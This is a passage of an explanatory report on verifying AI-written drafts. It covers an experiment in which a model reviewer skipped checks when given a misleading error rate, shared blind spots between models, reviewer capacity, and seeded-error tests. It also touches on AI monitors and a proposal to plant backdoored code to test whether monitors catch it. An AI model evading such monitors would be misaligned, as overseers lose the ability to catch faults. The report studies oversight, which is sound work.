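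Lijo then let the model decide how much to check. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as 600. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worth doing if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. The model nearly always checked either all of a draft or none of it. When Lijo truthfully told it that 2% of drafts were wrong, it left three-quarters of them unchecked, and at 10% or more it checked every line.

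This made the reviewer easy to mislead. When Lijo gave the error rate as 3% instead of 30%, nine of 40 briefs (22.5%) went out wrong. Only 12 of the 40 contained an error, so the reviewer missed three-quarters of them. By the figures in its instructions, for each brief it saved an average of 21 minutes of checking but caused 135 minutes of later damage.

Lijo's warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the 3% figure was unverified but checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs still went out with an error. Each of the 20 times it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so its failures came only from not looking.

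For work like this, the simplest remedy is to take the decision about whether to check away from the model. A program can compare nine figures with nine lines of a filing every time, whatever anyone believes about the drafter. Lijo used such a program to score the finished briefs. Where the check needs a model, the organisation can set a minimum number of lookups and leave the drafter's reputation out of the model's instructions.

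Adding a reviewer can also be wasteful. Having Sonnet review Haiku's drafts cost more than twice as much as having Sonnet work alone, because the reviewer repeated most of the research to confirm work that was already right. The difference was tiny in dollars, since the experiment's more than 500 sessions would have cost $9.27 in total at list prices. Even so, a firm that uses a cheaper model for drafts to save money should count the cost of the review.

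The experiment tested one reviewing model on one kind of document, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. When the model had any lookups, it caught 89% of the wrong figures that belonged to another company in the same brief, compared with 44% to 67% of the other types of error.

### Shared blind spots

If one model writes a false statement because it learned something wrong, a second model may approve it because it learned the same thing. AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. Two models that were both wrong would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time by chance, but one closely related pair did so 97% of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more, and so did more accurate models, so better models are not necessarily more independent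 checkers.

Adding more models does not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of questions at least one of the 15 was right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent.

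Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much the overlap matters. Suppose two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The chance that both accept it is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, the average Gorbett and colleagues found for models from the same family, 4.2% get past both. Choosing the second model from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26 and the share that gets past both to 3.3%. Staying within the same family but choosing a checker that accepts only 5% of false claims lowers that share to 2.9%. In this example, halving the checker's error rate helps more than switching families.

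Their measurements on 15 openly available models support the same conclusion. The two correlations come from a method that reads a model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its written answer. With that method, pairing models from different families reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and with a variant, false agreement rose slightly. When models gave written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. That share would be lower in a draft with few false claims, but it is far too high for agreement to count as verification.

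Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The organisation asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, both have made a mistake. But if both confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one, the test misses the error.

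One result seems to contradict all this. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four AI code reviewers on 146 changes. Of the 617 places they flagged, 93.4% were each flagged by only one reviewer, and none by all four. This is a good reason to use two different reviewers, because each finds things the other does not. But the figures leave out any fault that all four missed, and some of the flags may have been false alarms.

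The best reply to the objection is that much of the check does not depend on any model's judgment. A search of a complete database will not find *Booth v. Allstate*, even if two models both treat the case as real. A made-up quotation will still be missing from the opinion, and faulty code will still fail a good test. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* likewise concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding, in which a model works from retrieved sources, rather than from a vote. Lijo's reviewer, a model from the same family as the drafter, fixed every error once it was given the relevant line.

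Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, propose making checks of research more independent by controlling what the checker sees. They would store each claim with links to its code and raw results, then give a checking agent the code and the method but withhold the results, so that it would have to reproduce the numbers instead of copying them. Human reviewers would judge the work's significance and novelty.

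The objection still holds when software judges whether a passage supports a claim, because two models can misread the passage in the same way. A person should therefore read the passages cited for important claims, even when both models approve. Software that checks a draft's citations also can't find a decision or safety requirement that the draft never mentions. Osmani sees the same gap in code, where AI reviewers rarely point out a requirement that nobody wrote down.

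## The view that the organisation must staff, limit and test the review

Every check described so far eventually needs a person to open the source, read the sample or judge the passage that the software could not settle. That person needs time, knowledge of the subject and the freedom to say no. Reviewers rarely control these things. Managers decide how many drafts arrive, how many hours reviewers get, and what happens to someone who holds up a release. On the fourth view, the organisation must therefore provide the hours, limit the number of drafts to what reviewers can check in that time, and test whether reviewers find errors.

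### Why reminders are not enough

Reminding everyone to check is the easiest response to a missed error, but it is probably not enough. Sullivan & Cromwell had already done so through compulsory training and an office manual, and its motion still contained fabricated quotations. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites evidence that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking, persisted even after people had received training and explicit instructions to verify.

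Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that industry guidelines and on-screen messages tell users to audit, review and double-check, but users have almost none of the tools they need to do this well. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, also request permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve.

The best evidence that the cause lies outside the individual still comes from the patent examiners, whose work suffered when promotions cut the time they had for each application. Warning them to be thorough would not have restored that time.

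### Green's critique and the replies to it

Green argues that requiring human review can fail and can also do harm. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms, such as the risk scores that some American judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant. Some policies restrict only decisions made entirely by machine, so an agency can comply by adding a person who approves everything. Others rely on officials to overrule bad recommendations, but officials often overrule good ones. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants, which pushed up detention rates. The strictest policies call for "meaningful" oversight by people who understand the algorithm, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

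If the review does not work, a rule requiring it makes everyone feel safer than they are and gives them somebody to blame. Green gives the example of a man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a mistaken facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated further, but the chief and the vendors were responsible for putting such a system into use.

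Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, but says how much is an open empirical question. His critics take up that question. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, notes that researchers still dispute the evidence on these biases and that nobody can say in general how reliable overseers are. He would design institutions assuming that overseers may lack skill or have the wrong incentives, test the overseers on the particular system they oversee, and publish the results.

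*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also finds the research mixed and examines what oversight needs in order to work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists the four conditions this work identified: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. A reviewer who receives a brief ten minutes before the deadline has no real access to the information, however good their intentions. The checks built into the work arose incidentally, so nobody had the job of replacing them. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), oversight does not arise incidentally, so an organisation has to assign people to it and train them.

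Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions. A judge cannot look up whether a defendant will commit another crime, whereas the reviewer of a brief can open the case it cites. His doubts about people's ability therefore apply less to checking sources than to reviewing forecasts and recommendations. His argument about false security applies to both, because it requires only that people trust a review that was never properly done. A consultancy that prints "reviewed by an expert" on every AI-written report gains its clients' trust whether or not the expert had time to read the report.

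Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that people can oversee it, and would let the public review and approve that justification. A company could similarly test its reviewers on a kind of AI draft before releasing any drafts of that kind.

### The capacity condition

Before asking how good the reviewers are, an organisation can work out whether they have enough time. Naito expresses this as a condition:

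V × L ≤ C

V is the number of drafts in a period, L is the reviewer time each draft needs at the depth the organisation requires, and C is review capacity, the reviewer hours available at that depth.

Suppose a consultancy produces 200 drafts a week, each needs half an hour of review, and its reviewers have 40 hours a week between them. Reviewing every draft properly would take 100 hours, so the coverage ratio is 40/100, or 0.4. The reviewers can give 80 drafts the full half hour and leave 120 unreviewed, or give all 200 twelve minutes each.

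The second choice looks better in the records because they show a review for every draft. It might also catch more errors, since reviewers find errors fastest at the start of a check. But no draft then gets the depth of review that the organisation decided it needed, and nobody who receives the drafts can tell. If the reviewers check 80 drafts properly, they can choose those in which an error would do the most harm, and the consultancy can mark the rest as unreviewed.

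Overloading reviewers can also make the drafts seem to improve. Suppose one draft in ten contains an error, which makes 20 errors a week. Reviewers catch 14 of them when they have enough time, but only eight when they are hurried. A manager who sees only the weekly count of errors caught may conclude that the drafts are getting better, when in fact the number of missed errors has risen from six to 12.

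The consultancy has several ways to meet the condition:

| Change | Drafts a week | Review time each | Hours needed | Hours available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 30 minutes | 100 | 40 |
| Hire more reviewers | 200 | 30 minutes | 100 | 100 |
| Produce fewer drafts | 80 | 30 minutes | 40 | 40 |
| Make drafts quicker to review | 200 | 12 minutes | 40 | 40 |
| Combine the last two | 120 | 20 minutes | 40 | 40 |

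The shorter times count only if the review has become easier, for example because the drafts are smaller or software has already matched the quotations. Telling reviewers to finish in 12 minutes does not change L, which is still half an hour, so the condition remains unmet.

### Why hiring alone falls behind

If the consultancy hires enough people to provide 100 hours and the work then grows by 30% a year, it will need 130 hours after one year, 169 after two and 220 after three. Naito calculates that doubling capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). Adding the same number of reviewers every year eventually fails too, because the load grows by a larger amount each year. To keep up, the workforce would also have to grow by 30% a year.

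A one-off saving runs into the same problem. Permanently removing 95% of the review work would delay the point when reviewers run out of hours by 11.4 years. Slowing the growth does more. With capacity fixed, halving the rate from 30% to 15% nearly doubles the time until that point. More accurate AI may not help if people respond by producing more. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

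The supply of volunteer reviewers may not grow at all. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, reports that submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025 and those to Springer Nature by more than 30%. In one large submission system, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled, so the number accepted probably held roughly steady, which is not enough when submissions are rising.

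According to Achim's mathematical model, review capacity could even shrink. Reviewers in the model offer more time when they expect it to contribute more to science. As papers become easier to produce, weak researchers can more easily imitate strong ones, so reviewers spend more of their time on weak papers and offer less of it. The result is theoretical and concerns unpaid reviewers, but an expert who spends each week correcting colleagues' AI reports might also start refusing requests.

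Naito's model is uncalibrated. The 30% is an illustration, and nobody has measured how fast the review load is growing in a real institution. Naito built the model for bodies such as patent offices, courts and journals, which cannot control how much people send them, and says it does not cover settings like a hospital whose fixed staff use AI for diagnosis. A company is closer to the hospital because it can decide not to generate the 201st draft. It can therefore use the condition to set a weekly limit on drafts rather than to predict collapse. If the company's output is stable, hiring reviewers may be enough.

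### Limiting the drafts

Institutions that are open to everyone have tried to limit what they receive. In October 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, restricted each person to two submissions a month. The European Patent Office charges extra for each claim (a numbered statement of what the patent protects) beyond 15 and each page beyond 35. Naito notes that applicants filed fewer claims after the office introduced its claim fees in 2008, but kept the same breadth of protection. In places where claims cost extra but length in effect does not, patent descriptions have been getting longer for two decades. The US patent office went further in 2007 and issued a rule that entitled applicants to no more than 25 claims. It rescinded the rule in 2009 after a court challenge.

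A company faces no such legal challenge from its own staff, but they may respond in the same way. If each team may submit ten drafts a week, it can put twice as much into each one. It would be better to limit review hours. Each team could have, say, five hours a week, and a 50-page report would use up more of them than a two-page memo. A person who asks an AI system for a long report would then leave their team less review time for other work.

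Naito proposes capping the hours reviewers actually spend and carrying unfinished work over to the next period. An institution would use its own records to find the daily workload at which missed errors and later reversals begin to rise, and set the cap below it. The cap protects reviewers from overload but does not shorten the queue. If 200 drafts arrive each week and reviewers finish 80, the backlog grows by 120 a week and after a month amounts to six weeks' work. The organisation therefore needs to limit the number of drafts as well as the hours.

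### Reviewers who are free to refuse

Giving reviewers enough time will not help if they suffer for using it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes "fictional human oversight", in which an organisation appears to keep human control while weakening it. The paper calls for tests of whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to use independent judgement. A simple sign of whether they can is whether a reviewer has ever stopped a release, and what happened to that person.

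Separating the roles removes the most obvious pressure. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the product launch has a reason to overlook mistakes that would delay it, so the reviewer should report to someone with no stake in the launch date. Outside reviewers can have similar motives, and Laux warns that auditors may be lenient with large technology companies to win repeat business.

Output targets create the same pressure less obviously. A reviewer who must finish 20 drafts a day can meet the target by approving them, since rejecting a draft takes longer. An organisation can instead set aside hours for review and accept that bad drafts will take up more of them. Paying reviewers per reported error would also be a mistake, since they could fill their reports with trivial errors.

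Rotation can prevent both tiredness and excessive trust. EU rules let airport security officers inspect X-ray images for 20 minutes at a time, then require a ten-minute break or a switch to another task. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, cites a study in which officers' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. The right limit is uncertain. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, studied officers at work for four months, and CASRA (2023) concluded that 30 to 40 minutes seemed feasible if officers could stop when their concentration faded. These figures do not apply to reading legal briefs, but the freedom to stop would probably help there too.

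The organisation rotates reviewers between teams so that they don't come to trust one team's work too much. Someone who has read the same team's drafts for two years may have stopped expecting mistakes. But a replacement won't know which mistakes the team tends to make. Laux acknowledges this drawback when discussing auditors and suggests some rotation combined with a minimum standard of competence. In an office, a new reviewer might take every fifth draft while the regular reviewer keeps the rest.

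The organisation can have a second person check a reviewer's work after a long run of approvals. If one draft in ten contains an error, the chance that 30 in a row are all clean is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so a reviewer who has approved 30 in succession has probably missed something. If only one in a hundred contains an error, the chance is 74%, and the run is little evidence of a missed error. The second reader should not know the first one's verdict. Such checks would guard against the growing leniency that Yu and colleagues found among code reviewers. Some institutions instead add scrutiny when the reviewer disagrees with the machine. Green mentions Allegheny County, whose child-welfare staff need a written justification and a supervisor's approval to overrule an algorithm, which makes agreeing with the algorithm easier.

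Reviewers who see one draft at a time may also miss a pattern across hundreds. Gaube and colleagues suggest adding people who look at results over days or weeks. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety officer watches for signs that the system is getting worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar mix, because individual approval turns into rubber-stamping when there is too much to approve. It would keep individual approval for decisions above a certain value or affecting vulnerable people.

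### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

These measures give reviewers a fair chance of finding errors, but an organisation still needs to know whether they do. It can find out by planting some. Suppose a manager has 20 seeded errors placed in a month's drafts. Reviewers find 14 of them, a catch rate of 70%, and also find 35 real errors. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, those 35 are 70% of the real errors that were present:

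35 ÷ 0.70 = 50

About 50 real errors were present, so about 15 escaped.

The calculation works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Suppose the reviewers found all ten planted errors that were invented cases, but only four of the ten that were real cases cited for points they do not support. The overall catch rate is still 70%. But if all the real errors were of the harder kind, the reviewers were catching only 40% of them, and the 35 they found would imply that about 88 were present and 53 escaped. An organisation should therefore report a separate catch rate for each kind of error.

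Twenty planted errors are also too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. Finding 14 of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate from about 48% to 85%, which would put the number of real errors between about 41 and 73. Planting more each month, or combining several months, would narrow the range. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that planting more errors still won't measure how often reviewers catch the kinds nobody thought to plant. Omissions are especially easy to leave out of such a test, although a tester can create one by deleting a necessary safety step from a procedure.

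*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, describes how to plant an error. The tester first establishes the right answer independently and keeps a verified copy, then changes one thing. Later steps compare a neutral condition with an explicit request to audit, and locate the error by quoting evidence and redoing the calculations. An organisation could adapt this to its human reviewers by giving them ordinary instructions for some drafts and asking them to audit others. It could also require them to show where a draft goes wrong, so that a vague suspicion doesn't count as finding the error. If reviewers find errors only when asked to audit, they are able to find them but don't normally look hard enough. If they miss errors under both instructions, they may need more time, better access to sources or more knowledge of the subject.

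Someone other than the reviewer must keep a list of every planted error and remove them all before release. Otherwise the test could add errors to the released work.

### Test images in airport baggage screening

Airports have used seeded errors for years. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer notices. In the EU, many airports retrain officers who miss too many test images and let them return to screening only after they pass a test. The system also gives officers regular feedback, which they couldn't get from real bombs because those are too rare. People tend to miss things they hardly ever see, so the test images may improve detection as well as measure it.

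*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that officers at one European airport caught 88% of the test images. The researchers then asked 51 officers to rate 600 of those images. After correcting for the extra missed images in this sample, they estimated that 34% of the test images looked unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object. In others, it lay where no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. Because such images are easier to spot, the 88% probably overstates how often officers would catch a real weapon.

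The scores are still useful for comparisons. Officers who do better on test images also do better on a separate certification test, so an airport can use the scores to see who needs training or whether a change in working conditions helps. Likewise, if reviewers' catch rate on similar planted errors fell from 80% to 60%, an office could trust that the decline was real, even if neither figure is exactly right for real errors.

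Evidence from AI work itself is still missing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, throughout the work that AI agents do at AI companies, and measuring the share that neither AI monitors nor people identify. According to the paper, nobody has yet run a comparable test of the human reviewers, or at least published one. The airport results show that an organisation can run such tests daily on a large scale, but not how many errors a reviewer of AI drafts would catch.

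### Why approval counts and reviewing time are weaker measures

Most organisations could easily count approvals without planting errors, but a 95% approval rate may mean either that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them. Some of the guidance Green examined treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that no human is really making the decision. A reviewer can pass that test by rejecting good recommendations, as the American judges often did.

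Review time is useful mainly as a warning. Nobody can verify 27 citations in two minutes, so a two-minute approval of the *Lacey* brief would have been worth investigating. A long review proves much less, because someone can spend an hour improving the prose without opening any of the cases. An organisation also can't rely on reviewers' own judgement of how well they did. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. The participants were confident, but they missed defects that produced no visible failure because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed them.

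Catch rate measures what the review is meant to do, but it can mislead on its own. A reviewer who objected to every sentence would catch every planted error, so the test should include sound drafts and count false alarms. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests following a random selection of outputs and recording what review each received, what defects came to light, how serious they were and how long they took to appear. This complements the planted-error test because the errors are real, but the results arrive late and omit any error that nobody discovers.

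### Cost, delay and reviewers who recognise the tests

The obvious objection is cost, since properly reviewing every draft in the consultancy example would take another 60 hours a week. Supporters can answer that the consultancy doesn't have to pay for those hours. It can decide openly that some drafts need no review, or produce fewer drafts. But it can't honestly pay for 40 hours of review and tell clients they are getting 100. Testing the reviewers need not be expensive, because they would have read the drafts anyway. The extra work is in preparing the planted errors and removing them afterwards.

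The objection about delay is harder to answer. A limit on drafts makes somebody wait, and waiting can do more damage than an error, for example when a court may freeze a company's assets only if its creditors ask in time. Naito would give priority to time-critical work, defined by the type of proceeding rather than the content of the submission. An office would have to reserve hours for this work in advance and keep the category narrow, or every draft would be treated as urgent. Naito also points out that overloaded institutions already ration review, by delaying it or by paying less attention. An explicit limit at least lets people see who is waiting and argue about the order.

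A more serious problem is that reviewers may learn to recognise the tests, which raises the catch rate while real errors get through as before. In the airport study, 65% of the test images placed among loose items in a tray looked unrealistic, which could give them away, compared with only 8% of those placed inside bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend using bags more often, especially cluttered ones, while keeping some tests in the trays so that officers don't stop looking there. For drafts, the organisation can similarly reuse mistakes its own AI tools have made, put them in complex passages as well as simple ones, and vary their type and timing. Reviewers can know that any draft might contain a planted error, as long as they can find it only by doing the check they are supposed to do.

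A low catch rate should have consequences for the organisation as well as the reviewer. If reviewers miss planted errors because they are short of time, the organisation can add reviewing hours or cut the number of drafts. If they still miss them with enough time and the sources open, it has to find reviewers who know the subject better, go back to having someone write from the sources, or stop releasing that kind of draft.

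## Can a reviewer who did not do the work find its errors?

All four views depend at some point on a person noticing a mistake made by someone or something else. In experiments, people find some errors in work they had no part in, but they often miss more than half, and they do worse when a wrong answer seems to have a source.

### Prompts that force the reader to think

An experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) is one of the closest to ordinary office review. They gave 214 people in Britain and the United States five writing tasks, such as analysing 971 words of product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw the source material, a plan from an AI system and a draft that followed the plan. Ghosh and colleagues had prepared these in advance, so everyone reviewed the same text. Three plans contained a planted error, which carried over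 into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps.

Participants first rated how ready the work was to use. The 60 people in the control group then clicked a button to continue. Another 45 had to choose a step in the AI system's plan and work out the assumptions behind it. Another 50 picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed, and the remaining 59 answered both kinds of question. Designers call these prompts cognitive forcing functions, because a person can't proceed without stopping to think. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which could earn a bonus if it was good. The researchers checked whether the feedback identified the error.

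People who had looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who had answered the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed reliably from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt was the most effective at reducing overreliance. Their main results show only that it worked better than the what-if prompt, which may have been worse than no prompt.

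An appendix makes even this uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues report accuracy of 33% with the assumptions prompt, 52% with no prompt and 58% with the what-if prompt, which reverses the order in the main results. They nevertheless describe the two sets of results as consistent. People also did better on the tasks that contained errors in the adjusted analysis, but worse in the unadjusted figures. Both contradictions would disappear if right and wrong answers had been swapped by mistake in the adjusted analysis, but that is only a guess. Until someone resolves these contradictions, the experiment is weak evidence for adding any such prompt.

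In separate interviews with 12 people, seven did not read the source material until the AI system had produced its plan and draft. The prompts often sent people back to it, which may be how they help. An organisation could get the same benefit more directly by telling reviewers to open the source. Staff approval is a poor basis for choosing a prompt. In the main experiment, participants rated the combination of both prompts as the most helpful, but it did not reliably reduce overreliance.

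### Warnings, sources and the effort of checking

For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Among those who answered a question about checking, about 75% said they checked its output at least some of the time. But nobody observed what the respondents did, and a person who once looked up a doubtful date could truthfully give that answer.

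The gap between knowing and checking matters most when an organisation backs the AI system, as an airline does with the chatbot on its website. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies relevant to this situation. It distinguishes between doubting an answer, trying to verify it, verifying it successfully, and relying on it. Most of the studies measured only reliance. A customer who follows wrong advice may never have doubted it, or may have checked it and missed the error, and these two problems need different remedies.

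General warnings did little. In one trial, medical students who saw the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who did not see it. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail was more useful, and in one study it helped them find errors in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues also suspect that an organisation undermines its own warnings when it advertises a tool as reliable. They found few field studies of AI advisers, so it is not known how much an organisation's endorsement makes people less careful.

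In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against what they gain by checking. Earlier research had often treated overreliance as a fixed weakness of human thinking. In five experiments, 731 people in total tried to solve mazes with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. As Lijo's formula would predict, they followed wrong advice less often when an explanation made it easy to check, and also when a right answer earned them more money.

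Later work has shown that a language model's explanation often does little to help people check its answer. In the maze, a person could follow the suggested route and see whether it hit a wall, but a paragraph of reasoning gives the reader more text to check. Blanchard and colleagues describe a large experiment from 2025 in which explanations made people rely more on answers, whether they were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when they had links to sources or could see contradictions within an explanation.

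Making people more cautious also doesn't necessarily improve their judgment. In another 2025 experiment, 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities with AI advice. Researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but people generally became no better at telling good advice from bad. If an office adopted such measures, its reviewers might reject more drafts, including sound ones.

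### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

Professional skill doesn't reliably protect people from a persuasive wrong answer. In 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had access to GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it worked about 25% faster and produced better work.

The researchers chose another task to lead the model to a wrong answer. Consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The spreadsheet alone pointed to the wrong brand, and the interviews explained why. About 84% of the consultants without AI answered correctly, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it, an average difference of 19 percentage points. A short training session in using the model did not prevent this drop in accuracy.

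GPT-4 dates from early 2023, and current models are far more capable and might well solve this case, so the 19-point figure does not show how often people go wrong with today's tools. Even in 2023 it did not measure how often the model failed in normal work, because the researchers had picked a task on which it would fail. People using current models may still behave as the consultants did. The consultants could have found the right answer in the interviews they were given, as most of their colleagues did, but many adopted the model's answer instead. Blanchard and colleagues write that even experts may struggle to recognise where an AI system is likely to perform badly. Better models could make this harder, since their remaining errors will be in places where people have less reason to look.

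The experiment also differs from reviewing a finished draft. The consultants did the task themselves and could use the model as they worked, so they should have known the material better than a reviewer who receives the result.

### Doctors who see wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias directly by giving doctors advice that is deliberately wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

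| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. Having the image in front of them throughout did not prevent these errors. Part of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped, since the comparison is between correct and wrong suggestions rather than between wrong suggestions and none.

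Another experiment did measure how people performed without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that among 223 health professionals, correct AI advice raised the probability of a correct decision tenfold, while wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were alone. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, which fits the maze results.

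Showing doctors the source can mislead them too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians who treat skin conditions. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with the passages it cited. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

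The most revealing cases are the 48 in which a physician had been right and the AI system was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited passages supported the system's answer, but in only eight of 23 when they thought at least one did. None of those passages could have proved a wrong answer. A passage could be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that would settle the question, and the physicians often failed to notice this. A reviewer making the same mistake would accept a citation to a real court case that does not address the point it is cited for.

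Those 48 decisions are a small sample, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the quality of the citations. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the system's answer, so some may have believed the answer first and then read support into the source. Either explanation should concern reviewers, who normally read a draft's claims before opening the sources.

Other results are more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI system. The system's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations (about 2%), which might have led the pathologists to trust it too much, but a pathologist made a harmful switch to the wrong answer in only 12 of those 120. This result can't be compared directly with the mammogram figures, because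 it counts only harmful changes of mind, while the mammogram study counts all wrong classifications. But it shows that specialists can work with a real system without adopting most of its errors.

Reviewing written drafts seems to be harder. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-written messages to patients. Physicians reviewing the messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. They caught omissions about as often as false statements, perhaps because a doctor who knows what a patient needs to hear can spot a missing warning without a source.

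### Double checks of medication

Hospitals have long required a second nurse to check high-risk drugs before a patient receives them. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses did the required check more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

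Suppose a doctor orders 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram for a child who weighs 12 kilograms, so the right dose is 180 milligrams. A nurse misreads the weight as 14 kilograms and prepares 210 milligrams. If she tells a colleague "14 kilos at 15 milligrams, so 210", the colleague can check the multiplication, find it correct and approve the wrong dose. A colleague who works out the dose from the child's chart gets 180 milligrams and sees that the two doses differ.

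If the second nurse sees the first answer, she no longer has to work out the dose. She only has to decide whether 210 sounds acceptable, and she may reuse the wrong weight without noticing. Two such checks protect the patient much less than two independent ones would, though the record contains two signatures either way. The same problem arises with AI models that share blind spots.

A reviewer of an AI draft is nearly always like a second nurse who hears the first nurse's answer before working out their own. The AI has already chosen the cases, interpreted them and drawn a conclusion, so a reviewer who reads the draft from the start tends to judge whether it sounds right.

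Simulations suggest that many double checks are also incomplete. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could have caught 29 errors at the double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error but did not notice it. In the exercise described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff found or avoided a median of six of the eight planted hazards but completed a median of only one of the seven double-check items. They could evidently notice many hazards without the formal procedure, though only 55% noticed a documented allergy.

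None of this proves that an independent check would fail. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether two checks are better than one. Most of the studies it reviewed had not established whether the second check was independent. The intensive care study itself found a 30% lower risk of omitted doses where staff had double-checked a prescription, but it did not assign the checks at random, so the staff who checked may have been more careful in other ways.

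### When people make a good draft worse

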